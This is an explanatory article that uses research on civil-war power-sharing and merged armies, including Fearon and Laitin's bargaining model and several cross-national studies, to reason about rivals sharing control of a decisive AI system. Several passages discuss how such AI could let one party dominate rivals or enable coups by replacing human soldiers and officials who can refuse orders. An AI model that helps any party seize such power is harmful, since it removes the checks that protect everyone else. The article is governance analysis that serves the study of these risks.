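# Power-sharing and merged armies after civil wars as evidence on shared control of AI

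## What power-sharing and military integration are, and why they are compared with shared control of AI

Power-sharing is an agreement that guarantees former enemies shares of government offices, the army, territory or economic resources. It is a common way of ending civil wars. Many of these agreements also provide for military integration, which means merging the fighters and officers of former enemy forces into one national army. Political scientists have studied which of these arrangements last and why, and their findings may bear on the control of AI. Some researchers think an AI system could become strong enough that whoever controlled it would dominate everyone else. If so, it matters whether rivals could share control of that system, as some former enemies have shared control of one army.

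Power-sharing usually follows a civil war that neither side won. *Crafting Peace* (Hartzell and Hoddie, 2007) counts 108 civil wars in which the fighting stopped, at least for a time, between 1945 and 1999. One side won outright in 55 of them. Another 38 ended in a negotiated settlement, an agreement reached while both sides could still fight. Eleven ended in truces that mostly put off the political questions, and in the last four an outside power imposed the terms or negotiated them with only one side. Negotiated settlements became the usual ending in the 1990s. The book traces the demand for power-sharing to deadlock, when neither side can dictate the terms and each worries about how the other would use the state's armed forces once its own fighters have gone home.

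### The four dimensions of power-sharing

Hoddie (2014), in *Managing Conflict after Civil War*, credits the idea of power-sharing to the political scientist Arend Lijphart, who studied how Austria, Belgium and the Netherlands guaranteed their minorities a place in government. Hartzell and Hoddie later adapted it to civil wars in *Institutionalizing Peace* (2003), which sorts the terms of settlements along four dimensions: political, military, territorial and economic.

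Colombia is a clear example of political power-sharing. Its Conservative and Liberal parties had fought repeated civil wars, and in 1957 they agreed to share power equally. For sixteen years the presidency alternated between them every four years, and each party held half the seats in congress. Such an arrangement rests on a parity rule, which fixes equal or capped shares of posts for each group. PeaceRep, a research consortium on peace processes, also lists the mutual veto as a form of political power-sharing. This veto lets each party block a decision of the shared body.

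Territorial power-sharing gives a group its own region to run without making the region independent. A 1990 agreement in Nicaragua offered the Contra rebels 23 self-governing zones in which to disband and return to civilian life. Economic power-sharing concerns money and resources. The Philippine government's 2014 settlement with the Moro Islamic Liberation Front, a rebel movement on the island of Mindanao, committed it to sharing revenue from Mindanao's natural resources with a new regional government. An example of military power-sharing is South Africa's settlement of the 1990s, which required the army of a white-minority government to become a multiracial force.

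Some of these arrangements require former enemies to make decisions jointly, and others let them decide separately. Colombia's two parties had to govern together, while a Contra zone in Nicaragua was meant to run its own affairs. Two states could likewise divide power over AI by each running its own system, or they could run one system together and have to keep agreeing about what it does.

Hartzell and Hoddie argue that a gap in one dimension of power-sharing can undermine the others. In a country prone to coups, a cabinet seat is of little use if the other side commands all the troops, so peace talks focus heavily on the army. Shared control of the army is also the closest parallel in the civil war record to shared control of a decisive AI system.

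### Merging armies, and how deep a merger goes

Military power-sharing is a broader term than military integration, and scholars do not agree on what it covers. Bell, Gluckstein and colleagues (2018), in *Military Power-Sharing and Inclusion in Peace Processes*, count joint command structures, mergers of forces, and quotas for ethnic groups or ex-combatants in the army and police as military power-sharing. An agreement can therefore share military power without merging the armies. Under the Dayton agreement, which ended Bosnia's war in 1995, for example, the Bosnian Serbs neither fully disarmed nor joined the government's army. Units that a party keeps under its own command after an agreement are called retained forces. Bell and colleagues advise negotiators to ask early whether a proposal will produce one army, or separate forces that are one army only in name.

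Integration in the strict sense also depends on rank. A victorious army may well let its beaten enemies enlist, but seldom at their old rank. Licklider (2013), in the working draft *Merging Competing Militaries after Civil Wars*, uses "integration" only when people enter the new army in positions similar to their old ones, so that a rebel colonel, for example, joins as something like a colonel.

The main argument for military integration is that it eases rebels' fear of disarming. When a rebel group hands in its weapons while the government keeps its own, places in the army give the group some protection against what may follow. Integration also employs some fighters who might otherwise take up arms again, though usually only a few, because most countries need a smaller army after a war. But Bell and colleagues point out that merging forces often enlarges an army when it should shrink, and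 can weaken central command over it.

How far a merger has gone is harder to judge than whether one took place. Krebs and Licklider (2016), in *Misplaced Faith in Military Integration after Civil War*, use three measures:

- The balance of numbers, that is, whether the new army draws overwhelmingly on one side's fighters or on certain populations.
- The mixing of units. Soldiers may serve alongside former enemies according to their skills, or in separate units sorted by old loyalty or ethnic group.
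- Senior command, where the test is whether one group holds most of the top posts.

An army can do well on one measure and badly on another. If half the soldiers come from each side but every battalion comes from only one, the army can split in two along battalion lines. If the battalions are mixed but one side supplies all the generals, the other side has given up its weapons and gained little say over their use. Licklider found that nine of the eleven countries in his project took in former enemies as individuals rather than as whole units, even though mixing at the lowest level sounds like the riskiest step. The exceptions were Sudan, after its 1972 settlement, and Bosnia.

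Krebs and Licklider examined the same eleven countries, and they doubt that merging armies does much by itself to keep the peace. They judged integration substantial in Burundi, Lebanon and Mozambique, shallow in the Philippines, Rwanda, Sudan and Zimbabwe, and mixed in Bosnia, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Sierra Leone and South Africa. These ratings depend partly on judgment. Licklider's draft had called Rwanda a major success because the victorious army absorbed roughly 50,000 people, including former enemy soldiers. The two verdicts may rest on different measures, since an army can take in many former enemies and still keep them out of the top ranks.

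Peace agreements often call for military integration. Krebs and Licklider cite one count in which nearly 40 percent of the settlements for the 128 civil wars of 1945 to 2006 provided for some form of it. The base of that percentage is a little unclear, because Good Authority's *Uniting warring armies after a civil war sounds like a good idea* (2016), by the same two scholars, attributes the figure to Caroline Hartzell but refers to 128 settlements, not 128 wars. If some of the wars ended without a settlement, the two versions give different totals. Either way, the figure counts what agreements called for, not what the parties carried out. In a study Hoddie cites of 16 agreements from 1980 to 1996 that promised military power-sharing, the parties fully carried out that promise in only half.

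Outsiders also do much to bring about these mergers. Hartzell (2014), in *Mixed Motives*, tested several explanations for why settlements increasingly call for merged armies, and Licklider reports that outside involvement was the best predictor in her study of the 128 wars. In eight of the eleven countries that Licklider and Krebs examined, international actors played a decisive or major role in the merger.

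### Decisive AI capability and shared control

Decisive AI capability means an AI system strong enough that whoever controls it alone could overpower or permanently dominate their rivals. The forum essay *Towards mutually assured cooperation* uses a similar term, "decisive-capability AGI", for a system able to dominate by military or economic means or in cyberspace. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that can do most of the intellectual work people do.) The essay adds that people will probably recognise the threshold only after someone has crossed it. Chatham House, the British foreign-policy institute, similarly describes the prize of the current AI race as a national advantage that rivals could not match.

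Nobody knows whether such a system will exist. Forethought's *AGI and World Government*, a note from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, says the first project to build AGI might become a de facto world government. It also says that not much may happen, because bottlenecks slow progress and competitors soon catch up. The comparison with armies matters mainly in the first case, because if the lead is temporary, the rivals are closer to ordinary competitors.

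The parties would have to control both a trained AI model and the computers that run it. The model consists of numbers, called model weights, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computers can run it. The computers are much harder to hide than the weights. According to *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a project to build superintelligence by current methods would need the very largest data centres, although better algorithms or training spread over many sites could change that. If one party copies the weights, each side has the whole model, rather than only a part as when an army splits, and the party with more computers can make more use of it.

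Shared control means that no single party can direct the army or AI system in important matters without the others' consent. This is stricter than sharing the proceeds. Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) proposes that AGI companies have shareholders all over the world, but such a shareholder could profit from a system without being able to stop anyone from using it. Control can also be shared over only some decisions. The central proposal in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) gives other countries a real say over a few decisions and leaves daily operations to the United States.

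People who want AI development pooled mostly do so because they distrust any single owner. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* points out that even dictators need soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders, and that an AI workforce loyal to one leader would remove this check. Another worry is that a country facing permanent subordination might strike before its rival's system is ready. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* lists benefits of an international project that include more constraint on any one country, greater legitimacy and possibly a longer lead over competitors, which would leave time to pause. The drawbacks it lists are more bureaucracy and the risk of falling behind.

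### Where the comparison comes from

The idea that rivals might jointly own an AI system dates back to at least 2017, when *Servant of Many Masters* considered two nations, allies or adversaries, deciding whether to cooperate in deploying a very powerful AI. If they cannot agree on what a jointly owned system should do, each may prefer to build its own, and the resulting race leaves both less time for safety. The first author's stated aim was to start research on AI designs that suit joint ownership. *TASRA* (2023), a survey of large-scale risks from AI, suggests that technical means of sharing control could help prevent wars over how powerful systems are used.

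Writers on shared control of AI have looked for precedents mostly among large government projects and international institutions. They most often cite the Manhattan Project and CERN, the European physics laboratory. Forethought adds Intelsat, the international body that set up the first global satellite communications network. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) draws its lessons from international security agreements. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) discusses CERN, the F-35 fighter programme, and joint ventures in oil and pharmaceuticals. It rejects a joint project between the United States and China as neither feasible nor desirable.

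A short search of the web and research preprints in October 2026 found no work on AI that draws on civil-war settlements, though such work may well exist. For now, the comparison is an inference from research on civil wars that was not written about AI. *New Armies from Old*, the 2014 book that includes Hartzell's chapter, also compares merged militaries with corporate mergers, which is a partial precedent for extending the comparison to firms.

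Merged armies are compared with shared control of AI because one partner could use a national army to destroy another, as it could a decisive AI system, and the partners in a merged army know this. CERN's members, by contrast, pooled money for expensive equipment, and none of them could have used a particle accelerator to subdue the others. The comparison is weaker in two other respects. After a civil war the two sides generally have to live in one country, while the United States and China can each leave a joint project and build AI alone. Outsiders have also pressed many smaller countries to merge rival forces, but it is hard to name one that could press the United States and China into a merger.

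An argument in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) closely resembles the civil-war problem, though the paper doesn't mention it. The paper describes a deal in which the United States and China agree in advance that whoever wins the race to superintelligence will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Each should prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of future power and resources to a 20 percent chance of all of it. The expected share is the same either way, so this holds only if the first fifth is worth more than any later fifth, which is plausible if the first fifth includes survival. But once one side has superintelligence, it no longer has a reason to give the other its share. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, in which a deal that would benefit both sides fails because neither can bind itself to keep it once its power grows.

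## Why former enemies find it hard to share an army

Merging two armies is dangerous because each side must give up its own army before it can be sure of the other. *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* (Walter 1997) uses this danger to explain why only 20 percent of civil wars between 1940 and 1990 ended in negotiated settlements, compared with 55 percent of wars between states. Walter argues that enemies in a civil war can often agree on elections, land or offices, but their talks fail because neither side can credibly promise to keep the bargain after the other has disarmed, which is the military form of the commitment problem.

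### Disarming removes the means of enforcement

The two sides in a civil war have no border to retreat behind. They have to disband their forces or merge them, and as they do so each gives up its only means of punishing the other for breaking the agreement. No neutral police force or trusted court yet exists to enforce it instead. When two states make peace, each keeps its army. If one of them cheats, the other can fight again, and it may be no worse off than before the treaty because it has had time to rest and resupply. States can also set up buffer zones, find allies or inspect each other's forces.

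The danger remains even when both sides have good intentions, because each knows that it will soon face a weakened opponent and that its opponent knows the same. A small violation can look like the start of an attack. For this reason, Robert Mugabe, a leader of the rebels in Rhodesia (now Zimbabwe), made control of the army his first priority. In 1977 he said he would rather let Ian Smith, the white prime minister, hold every seat in parliament while the rebels controlled the army than win a parliamentary majority and leave the army to Smith.

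Walter doubts that disarming slowly, a few units at a time on each side, would work. Any such plan eventually leaves one side unable to defend itself, and an opponent who means to cheat can wait for that moment. Even a 5 percent risk of annihilation may make a plan unacceptable. New joint institutions offer little reassurance either, because they have no track record and their first staff come from the two warring sides.

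### What an outside guarantor adds

Walter concludes that the parties need a guarantor, an outside party able and willing to punish whichever side breaks the agreement. The guarantor doesn't have to be neutral, but it needs its own reason to care about the outcome, enough force to punish either side, and a visible sign that it will act, such as troops already in place. In Zimbabwe the rebels signed in 1979 only after Britain agreed to send 1,200 Commonwealth troops and keep them there until a new government took office.

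Walter tested the idea on 41 civil wars, in 17 of which the two sides negotiated seriously. An outside power guaranteed the agreement in six of the 17, and all six settlements lasted at least five years. Only two of the other eleven negotiations, in Colombia in 1958 and Yemen in 1970, produced a settlement that lasted as long. The rivals in these two countries had no organised armies of their own to disband. Bands of armed peasants had done most of the fighting in Colombia, and Yemen's royalists had to bargain with tribal leaders for men before each large operation. The parties could buy the loyalty of the Colombian generals or the Yemeni tribes, so they avoided a dangerous period of disarmament.

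Guarantors may have picked wars that were about to end anyway. Walter replies partly by pointing to agreements that failed after the parties had settled the main terms. A 1985 accord in Uganda created a joint army and divided the leading posts on its military council, but Britain and Canada declined to join the planned peacekeeping force and the parties never carried out the accord. In Chad, rival factions formed a government of national unity in November 1979. The African peacekeepers they expected did not arrive on schedule, and the government had broken down by March 1980.

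These cases support Walter's explanation better than they support the perfect score. Chad counts as a war without a guarantee because the promised force never arrived, so the test partly excludes guarantors who did not deliver. Walter also counts Lebanon's 1976 agreement, which Syrian troops backed, as one of the six successes, but *Civil war termination* (Fearon and Laitin, 2008) lists a civil war in Lebanon that ended only in 1991.

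### A model of sharing and fighting

Walter explains why disarming is frightening, but not how frightening it has to be before both sides prefer war. In a working paper, Fearon and Laitin built a simple model of that choice. A government and a rebel group face each other over a series of periods, and controlling the state is worth a fixed amount in each one. If they fight, both suffer losses, and in any period either side may win, or neither. Typically, a foreign power entering or leaving the war decides the outcome. The winner keeps the state for good, and the loser suffers a penalty in every later period, which represents death, prison or other punishment.

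The government can instead offer the rebels a share of power. Fearon and Laitin assume that this arrangement breaks down immediately and one side seizes full control. The rebels' chance of being that side equals their share, so 40 percent of the offices gives them a 40 percent chance of ruling alone. The winner must then decide whether to bear the elimination cost of permanently removing the other side as a threat.

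Three promises fail in this model:

- Neither side can promise not to seize everything once both are in government.
- The side that seizes power cannot promise to spare the loser.
- A spared loser cannot promise not to fight again.

War is the only outcome when all three fail together. If the loser could promise to stay peaceful, the winner would have no reason to spend resources on removing it. If the winner could promise mercy, the loser would lose only its offices, and both sides would prefer some split of the odds to war. Fearon and Laitin stress that the winner can want to destroy the loser because it fears a new rebellion, even if it feels no hatred.

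### The condition for trying to share

Sharing and fighting are both gambles that can end in elimination. Fearon and Laitin show that some offer will suit both sides only if:

2c ≥ pd + k(1 − pδ)

- c is what a period of fighting costs each side.
- p is the chance that neither side wins in a given period.
- d is what a defeated side loses in each later period.
- k is the elimination cost.
- δ is how much a benefit in the next period is worth now, so 0.9 means nine-tenths of its value.

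The left side is what the two enemies together save by avoiding one period of war. The term pd is the attraction of fighting on, since neither enemy suffers the loser's fate until one wins. The last term is the one-time elimination cost, expressed as an equivalent amount per period of war.

Suppose control of the state is worth 20 per period and δ is 0.9, which makes permanent sole control worth 200. Each side has a 0.1 chance of victory per period, so p is 0.8. Let c be 3 and k be 2. If d is 5, fighting to the end is worth 100 to the government and about 43 to the rebels, or 10 and 4.3 per period. Both would therefore gain from a permanent split that gave the rebels between 4.3 and 10 of the 20 each period, if they could trust each other to keep to it.

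Because they can't, they have to compare war with a gamble on who will seize power. The right side of the condition is 0.8 × 5 + 2 × 0.28 = 4.56, and the left side is 6, so both are willing to try sharing. But there is little room for a bargain, because the rebels need a share of at least 37.4 percent and the government will offer no more than 39.5 percent. If d rises from 5 to 10, the right side rises to 8.56 and both keep fighting. The value of the state and the harm from a period of war haven't changed, but defeat is now worse and fighting postpones it.

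The condition is also harder to meet when the parties lose little by fighting or when stalemate is likely, and guerrilla wars often have both features. Parties may try to share control even if they don't trust each other. Fearon and Laitin call such attempts cynical and give Angola and Cambodia as examples. In both countries, each side gambled on winning an election sponsored by the United Nations, which would give it full control with smaller losses than war.

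### Why sharing lasts only if elimination is expensive

Meeting the condition brings the parties into a shared government but doesn't keep them there. With an elimination cost of 2, the first side to gain the upper hand will get rid of the other. For sharing to last, elimination must cost the winner more than it gains:

k > δ(Π − V)

Here Π is the value of permanent sole control and V is the government's value of fighting on. A winner that spares the loser faces a new war from the next period, which is worth 100 to it, while a winner that eliminates the loser keeps the full 200. With d at 5, the winner therefore gains from elimination unless its cost, k, exceeds 0.9 × (200 − 100) = 90, which is 45 times the cost in the example.

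Together, the two conditions imply that a small rise in the elimination cost, k, makes sharing less likely, because the winner will still eliminate the other side and the higher cost reduces the deal's combined value to both sides. With d at 5, the two sides stop trying to share once k passes about 7, and sharing can last only if k is above 90.

| Loss from defeat (d) | Elimination cost (k) | Right side of the condition, against 6 | Outcome |
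|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 4.56 | Both try sharing, which collapses at once |
| 10 | 2 | 8.56 | Both fight on |
| 5 | 50 | 18 | Both fight on |
| 5 | Above 90 | No longer applies | Sharing can last |

Above the threshold, the winner has a continuing reason to give its rival a share, because the rival can go back to war. Fearon and Laitin also sketch a version in which one side gets a chance to seize power in each period and declines it because the other would respond by fighting. A high elimination cost may not be enough to make both sides decline. In the example, either side would get 20 + 90 = 110 from seizing power for one period and then fighting, and no fixed division of 200 can give both sides that much. One side could still rule and pay the other to stay peaceful, but this would share only the benefits of office, because shared control also requires the ruling side to need the other's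 consent.

A guarantor of the kind Walter describes would make it harder for one side to eliminate the other, because the winner would also have to face an outside army. The parties may also misjudge at first how hard elimination would be. Fearon and Laitin suggest that the longer the rebels survive, the more the government doubts that it can destroy them, so sharing may become possible after years of war. They cite Fearon's *Fighting rather than Bargaining* (2007) for essentially the same argument.

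### Why deals between states should be easier

Fearon and Laitin expect states to reach compromises more easily than governments and rebels do, because each state keeps its territory and forces after the deal. If one state breaks the deal, the other is still armed and usually very hard or impossible to eliminate. This protection lasts only as long as those forces can defend the country, and a decisive AI capability might end it.

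Regional autonomy falls between the two cases, since rebels who run their own region may keep some forces and don't have to share an administration with the government. Fearon and Laitin find that wars over a region end in such compromises somewhat more often than wars over the central government end in power-sharing. But Walter found that separatist wars were no more likely than others to end in a settlement, and she suggests that governments refuse to give up territory for fear of encouraging other challengers. Timing may explain part of the difference, because her data stop in 1990 and most of the autonomy agreements that Fearon and Laitin count came later.

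### How quickly sharing breaks down

The model's harshest assumption is that sharing collapses immediately. Fearon and Laitin call it "stark" and say that a somewhat richer model would let sharing break down with some probability in each period. With d at 10, fighting is worth about 107 to the two sides combined, and sharing that collapses at once is worth 98, so they fight. If the parties instead divide the benefits until a chance to seize power comes up, and the probability of that is one half in each period, sharing is worth very slightly more than fighting. If the probability is one in ten, sharing is worth about 146. Former enemies may therefore accept a deal that both expect to fail eventually, provided that chances to seize power are rare.

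Chad's unity government lasted about four months, but this does not show that immediate collapse is the rule. Fearon and Laitin report that at least three of the nine deals they count for sharing central power fell apart "either quickly or slowly".

Meng, Paine and Powell (2023), in *Authoritarian Power Sharing*, a review of work on dictatorships, offer an explanation for why some deals last. They argue that a deal truly shares power only if breaking it would harm the ruler. Strong institutions can ensure that it would. Where institutions are weak, a powerful elite finds it hard to commit itself to a deal, as Powell (2024) also argues in *Power sharing with weak institutions*. The weaker partner then needs some force of its own, such as senior army posts or weapons it has kept.

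In *Self-Enforcing Power Sharing in Weak States*, Roessler and Ohls challenge the emphasis on outsiders. Drawing mainly on sub-Saharan Africa, they argue that power sharing can hold without outside enforcement when both the ruling group and its rival could credibly threaten to retake the state by force if excluded. In Fearon and Laitin's terms, each side would be hard to eliminate.

The forces that protect a partner in government can also help it overthrow the ruler, as Meng and colleagues point out. In Roessler and Ohls' account, a ruler who faces a strong rival reluctantly accepts the risk of a coup because the alternative is to risk civil war, and the ruling group's strength discourages the rival from trying to seize full power. Merging the armies can upset this balance because it places officers from both sides inside the force that could carry out a coup and breaks up the separate units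 that either side would need to fight its way back into power.

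## What cross-national studies find about power-sharing, merged armies and lasting peace

Merging armies could make peace more likely to fail by taking away each side's means to fight back, or it could help peace last by reassuring both sides. Political scientists have compared dozens of civil wars to find out which happens, and their results conflict, partly because they define power-sharing differently. A harder problem is that countries that adopt these arrangements may differ from countries that don't, in ways that also affect whether war returns.

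### Settlements that share more kinds of power

Some of the most encouraging results come from Hartzell and Hoddie, who studied the negotiated settlements of civil wars between 1945 and 1999. Peace was more likely to last when a settlement covered several of the four dimensions of power-sharing than when it covered only one or two, and the strongest settlements covered all four. Earlier research had mostly credited outside mediators and enforcers, so this finding drew attention to what the parties themselves had agreed.

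Each extra guarantee may help directly by covering a gap that the others leave. It may also work as a signal, since a side that planned to cheat would be less willing to give up much at the start. Johnson, in *Power-sharing, conflict resolution, and the logic of pre-emptive defection*, finds the signalling explanation incomplete. A government also gives something up when it grants an amnesty or invites peacekeepers, so if the sacrifice is what reassures rebels, these concessions should work about as well as a share of power does.

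Hartzell and Hoddie compare settlements only with one another, so their results can show which settlements last longest, but not how often enemies manage to share power in the first place.

### Why the counts run from nine to 53

Fearon and Laitin examined civil wars since 1955 and separated wars for control of the central government from wars over a region. Of the 70 wars for central power that had ended, only nine, or 13 percent, ended in power-sharing. Governments won outright in 31 and rebels in 17. In another nine, the government essentially won but made some concessions, and in the last four, foreign intervention stopped the fighting.

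The nine cases are Burundi, Cambodia, Colombia, El Salvador, Laos, Nicaragua, North Yemen, South Africa and Zimbabwe. The deals in Laos, Zimbabwe and Cambodia later failed, leaving one side in control. With so few cases, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 10 to 70 percent.

Other researchers find many more cases. Sambanis's 2020 review of this research, *Power-Sharing and Peace-Building*, notes that Hartzell and Hoddie identified over 30 in roughly the same period. Melani Cammett and Edmund Malesky later extended the same set of conflicts to 2010 and identified 53.

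Fearon and Laitin's number is low because they look at who ended up in control, regardless of what the parties signed. Guatemala's war ended in 1996 with a UN-sponsored peace agreement, which other researchers routinely call a negotiated settlement. Fearon and Laitin class the outcome as a government victory with concessions, because the army had almost crushed the guerrillas, who gained very little. They put Mozambique in the same category, while Johnson lists its 1992 agreement as a case of permanent political power-sharing. They also leave out Lebanon, because Syrian troops oversaw the peace there.

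A broader definition also includes regional self-government. Fearon and Laitin count this separately and find that 11 of the 48 regional wars that had ended (23 percent) produced substantial autonomy agreements. Adding these would raise their total to 20, still well below the other counts.

Some datasets record what a constitution provides even if nobody follows it. Sambanis gives the example of Cyprus, which one influential dataset lists among the best cases of inclusive power-sharing from 1975 to 2010. The 1960 constitution guarantees Turkish Cypriots a large share of government. But the island has been divided since Turkey invaded in 1974, and Turkish Cypriots live under an administration that the recognised government does not control.

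The strict count comes closer to measuring shared control than the longer lists, which also include agreements that gave the weaker side some offices or a region to run but no way to stop the government from using its troops. Even the strict count may include too many agreements, because dividing major posts does not always give each side a veto.

### Including rivals, dispersing power and constraining it

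Researchers have also asked whether some forms of power-sharing work better than others. *Power Sharing, Protection, and Peace* (Scott Gates and co-authors, 2016) distinguishes three forms. Inclusive arrangements give each group a place in the central government. Dispersive arrangements divide authority, usually among regions. Constraining arrangements limit what anyone in power may do, for example through courts that can overturn laws, a ban on soldiers sitting in the legislature, or guarantees of religious freedom.

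Sambanis reports that Gates and his co-authors find that constraining arrangements reduce conflict, particularly in countries that have recently had a civil war. They argue that this is because such limits protect ordinary people, while other forms of power-sharing mostly protect leaders. For instance, a rebel commander who gains a region to govern may still persecute smaller groups within it.

In a related study of democracies, Benjamin Graham, Michael Miller and Kaare Strøm (2017) ranked forms of power-sharing differently. They used 19 indicators of power-sharing in 180 countries between 1975 and 2010 to predict whether a democracy would survive another five years. Across all democracies, only constraining arrangements clearly improved the chances of survival. After civil wars, inclusive arrangements improved those chances and dispersive ones reduced them. When Sambanis repeated the analysis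 with a different list of civil wars, the estimates changed drastically. He also found substantial support for the view that regional autonomy makes renewed war less likely. The ranking is weak evidence for choosing one form of power-sharing over another because it depends on which list of wars a researcher uses.

Foreign backing may explain some of these differences. Sambanis describes a study with Nils-Christian Bormann and Mark Toukan of regional autonomy after civil wars. Autonomy was associated with a higher risk of renewed fighting when outsiders had helped the rebels during the war, and a lower risk when they had helped the government. Rebels who expect their foreign backer to return may demand more than the government will give, and the government may doubt that they will keep the deal. Sambanis considers these results inconclusive, but they suggest that an outside power committed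 to one party can weaken an agreement, whereas Walter's guarantor has to be ready to punish either party.

### Temporary shares and permanent guarantees

Johnson groups peace agreements by how long their guarantees last. Many create a coalition government that lasts only until the first election. Others change the constitution so that both sides keep some power whoever wins. In the Comoros, for example, the presidency rotates among the islands.

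The distinction matters because governments usually have the advantage in the first election. They control public money and official appointments, and they never disband their army completely. Rebels who disarm and then lose the vote have no way to recover what they gave up. Johnson therefore expects rebels to abandon a temporary deal while they still have troops, even if the government has kept its promises so far. In Angola in 1992, the peace process was on schedule until the rebel leader Jonas Savimbi did badly in the first round of the presidential election and went back to war.

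To test this, Johnson collected 124 settlements reached in 48 countries between 1975 and 2015. A settlement can involve several rebel groups, so Johnson analyzed each of the 168 pairs of a government and a rebel group separately. A pair counts as peaceful if the rebels stopped fighting within six months and stayed inactive for at least five years. Seventy-two pairs met that standard.

When Johnson combined all forms of power-sharing, they had no statistically significant effect. The picture changed when the model separated temporary from permanent political guarantees. For an otherwise average conflict, it predicted these chances of peace:

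| Political terms of the settlement | Predicted chance of peace |
|---|---|
| No political power-sharing | 58% |
| Temporary coalition only | 22% |
| Permanent constitutional guarantees | 94% |

A temporary coalition therefore did worse than no coalition. The prediction for permanent guarantees fell only to 91 percent when Johnson assumed a deadlier war and a larger government army.

The individual percentages are less certain than the direction of the results, because only about 22 of the 124 settlements contained permanent political guarantees and because the predictions change with how Johnson groups the settlements. In another version, Johnson combined permanent political guarantees and shares in military command into one category, central guarantees, and compared it with regional autonomy. The predicted chance of peace was 53 percent with central guarantees alone, 67 percent with autonomy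 alone and 92 percent with both. The coefficients imply only about 12 percent for settlements with neither, compared with 58 percent for settlements without political power-sharing in the table, partly because the comparison group now includes the temporary coalitions.

Johnson classes eight of 16 African settlements from 1990 to 2005 as constitutional and eight as temporary. All the constitutional ones ended the fighting between the parties, and none of the temporary ones did. But Angola, Burundi and Liberia each had a temporary deal that failed before a constitutional deal that held. By the time of the later deal, the parties had fought for longer and may have been more exhausted or surer of each other's strength, which could explain why it held. The result also depends on classification, since Johnson counts South Africa as constitutional although its guaranteed cabinet seats were temporary.

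Counting by pairs can also make a settlement look more successful than it was for the country as a whole. One rebel group may stop fighting while another, which the agreement left out, keeps fighting. *Peace for our time*, a study of rebellions after peace agreements, argues that power-sharing reduces violence only among the few who sign. Disputes over who gets the new posts can also split a rebel movement and start another rebellion.

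### Whether victory brings a longer peace

Sharing power could still be a worse way to end a war than letting one side win. Wucherpfennig's *Executive Power Sharing in the Face of Civil War* summarises several studies that find peace lasts longer after decisive victories than after power-sharing agreements. Monica Toft (2010) found this especially after rebel victories, and Joakim Kreutz (2010) found it after government victories. The usual explanation is that the winner destroys the loser's organisation, so nobody is left to start another war.

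Sambanis reports that Bumba Mukherjee (2006) similarly concluded that power-sharing works better when one side has won and then offers the loser a share than when the two sides negotiate it from a stalemate. A victor who can choose whether to share may be taking a smaller risk.

These studies compare wars that were not equally difficult. Parties tend to negotiate when neither can win, and such wars may be more likely to resume regardless of how they end. The studies also count the absence of fighting as success, even if the winner achieved it by eliminating the loser. A victory may bring a long peace, but a weaker party enters shared control to avoid being defeated.

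### Merging troops and sharing command

Most statistical studies of military integration find that war is less likely to return where the parties agreed to merge their armies. Licklider reviews these studies in *The Missing Link(s) Between Military Integration and Civil War Resumption* (Sustainable Security, 2017) and criticizes them for mostly treating all mergers as alike and for recording what the parties promised rather than what they did.

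*Civil War Settlements and the Implementation of Military Power-Sharing Arrangements* (Hoddie and Hartzell, 2003) examined 16 agreements from 1980 to 1996 that promised to share or divide military power, and found that full implementation significantly improved the prospects for peace. The sample is small, however, and the parties that kept their promises may have already wanted peace, or their peace may have lasted long enough for them to finish the job.

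Glassmyer and Sambanis (2008) were more pessimistic. In *Rebel—Military Integration and Civil War Termination*, which they call the first systematic study of these agreements, they found that merging rebels into the army had not been an effective way to build peace, often because the parties implemented the agreements poorly. Sambanis adds that such agreements rarely give rebels a credible guarantee of safety and mostly give them jobs. Both studies' findings could be true, because completed mergers may be associated with peace even if signing an agreement to merge makes little difference on average.

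Bussmann, a political scientist at the University of Greifswald, analysed 77 post-conflict societies and found that civil war was more likely to return if rebel forces stayed in separate units during integration, or if the military played an important part in the economy. The sample includes Spain, Mexico and the United Kingdom, where the conflicts differed greatly from a war between two large armies. The result for separate units is weaker evidence than it seems against the idea that retained forces protect the weaker side, because distrustful parties are more likely both to insist on separate units and to fight again.

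Johnson's distinction between troops and command is more directly relevant to shared control. About 52 percent of the settlements in that dataset provided for rebel soldiers to join the national army, but only about 19 percent gave rebel leaders places in the high command, the officer corps or the defence ministry. Rebel leaders who hand over their troops without gaining a say over the army give up their best bargaining tool and strengthen the government.

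The results fit that argument. In an average conflict, a settlement that merged only the troops had a predicted 29 percent chance of ending the fighting between the parties. If it also gave rebel leaders a share of command, the predicted chance was 82 percent. The coefficients imply roughly 38 percent for a settlement that did neither, and its difference from 29 percent could easily be random. The benefit therefore seems to come from sharing command, and earlier studies that did not separate the two may have attributed it to merging troops.

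Only about 23 settlements in the dataset shared command, and Johnson recorded what the agreements said, not what the parties later did. A post in the high command may also carry little authority. But this is the closest statistical evidence on joint direction of an army, and it agrees with the theory that rivals are more willing to pool their forces when they also share decisions about how to use them.

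### Eleven mergers examined one by one

Krebs and Licklider followed eleven mergers in detail to find out whether mergers themselves produce peace. Licklider had expected merging armies to be worthwhile but difficult, since it meant giving weapons to people who had recently been killing one another. The study led him to the opposite view on both points. None of the eleven armies collapsed from violence among its new recruits, but he found little sign that the mergers had prevented war.

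Grouped by depth, the eleven cases at first seem to show that deeper mergers do keep the peace. Krebs and Licklider's ratings of depth line up with what followed:

| Depth of merger | Countries | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow | Philippines, Rwanda, Sudan, Zimbabwe | Substantial violence resumed |
| Mixed | Bosnia, Democratic Republic of Congo, Sierra Leone, South Africa | Something close to durable peace |
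| Substantial | Burundi, Lebanon, Mozambique | Fairly durable peace |

By these ratings, violence resumed after all four shallow mergers and after none of the other seven. Krebs and Licklider nevertheless argue that neither the merger nor its failure decided whether fighting resumed in any of the eleven cases.

In the Philippines, the Moro National Liberation Front made peace because it was losing. Its weakness explains why it gained only a shallow merger and why a rival group, the Moro Islamic Liberation Front, took over the rebellion and continued the war. Sudan's peace broke down when President Nimeiri tried to deepen the merger and strengthen the central state, so the shallow merger did not cause the collapse. In Burundi and Mozambique, experts usually credit military stalemate and exhaustion for the peace. Lebanon's army is impressively mixed, but sectarian politics leave it largely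 unable to act inside the country.

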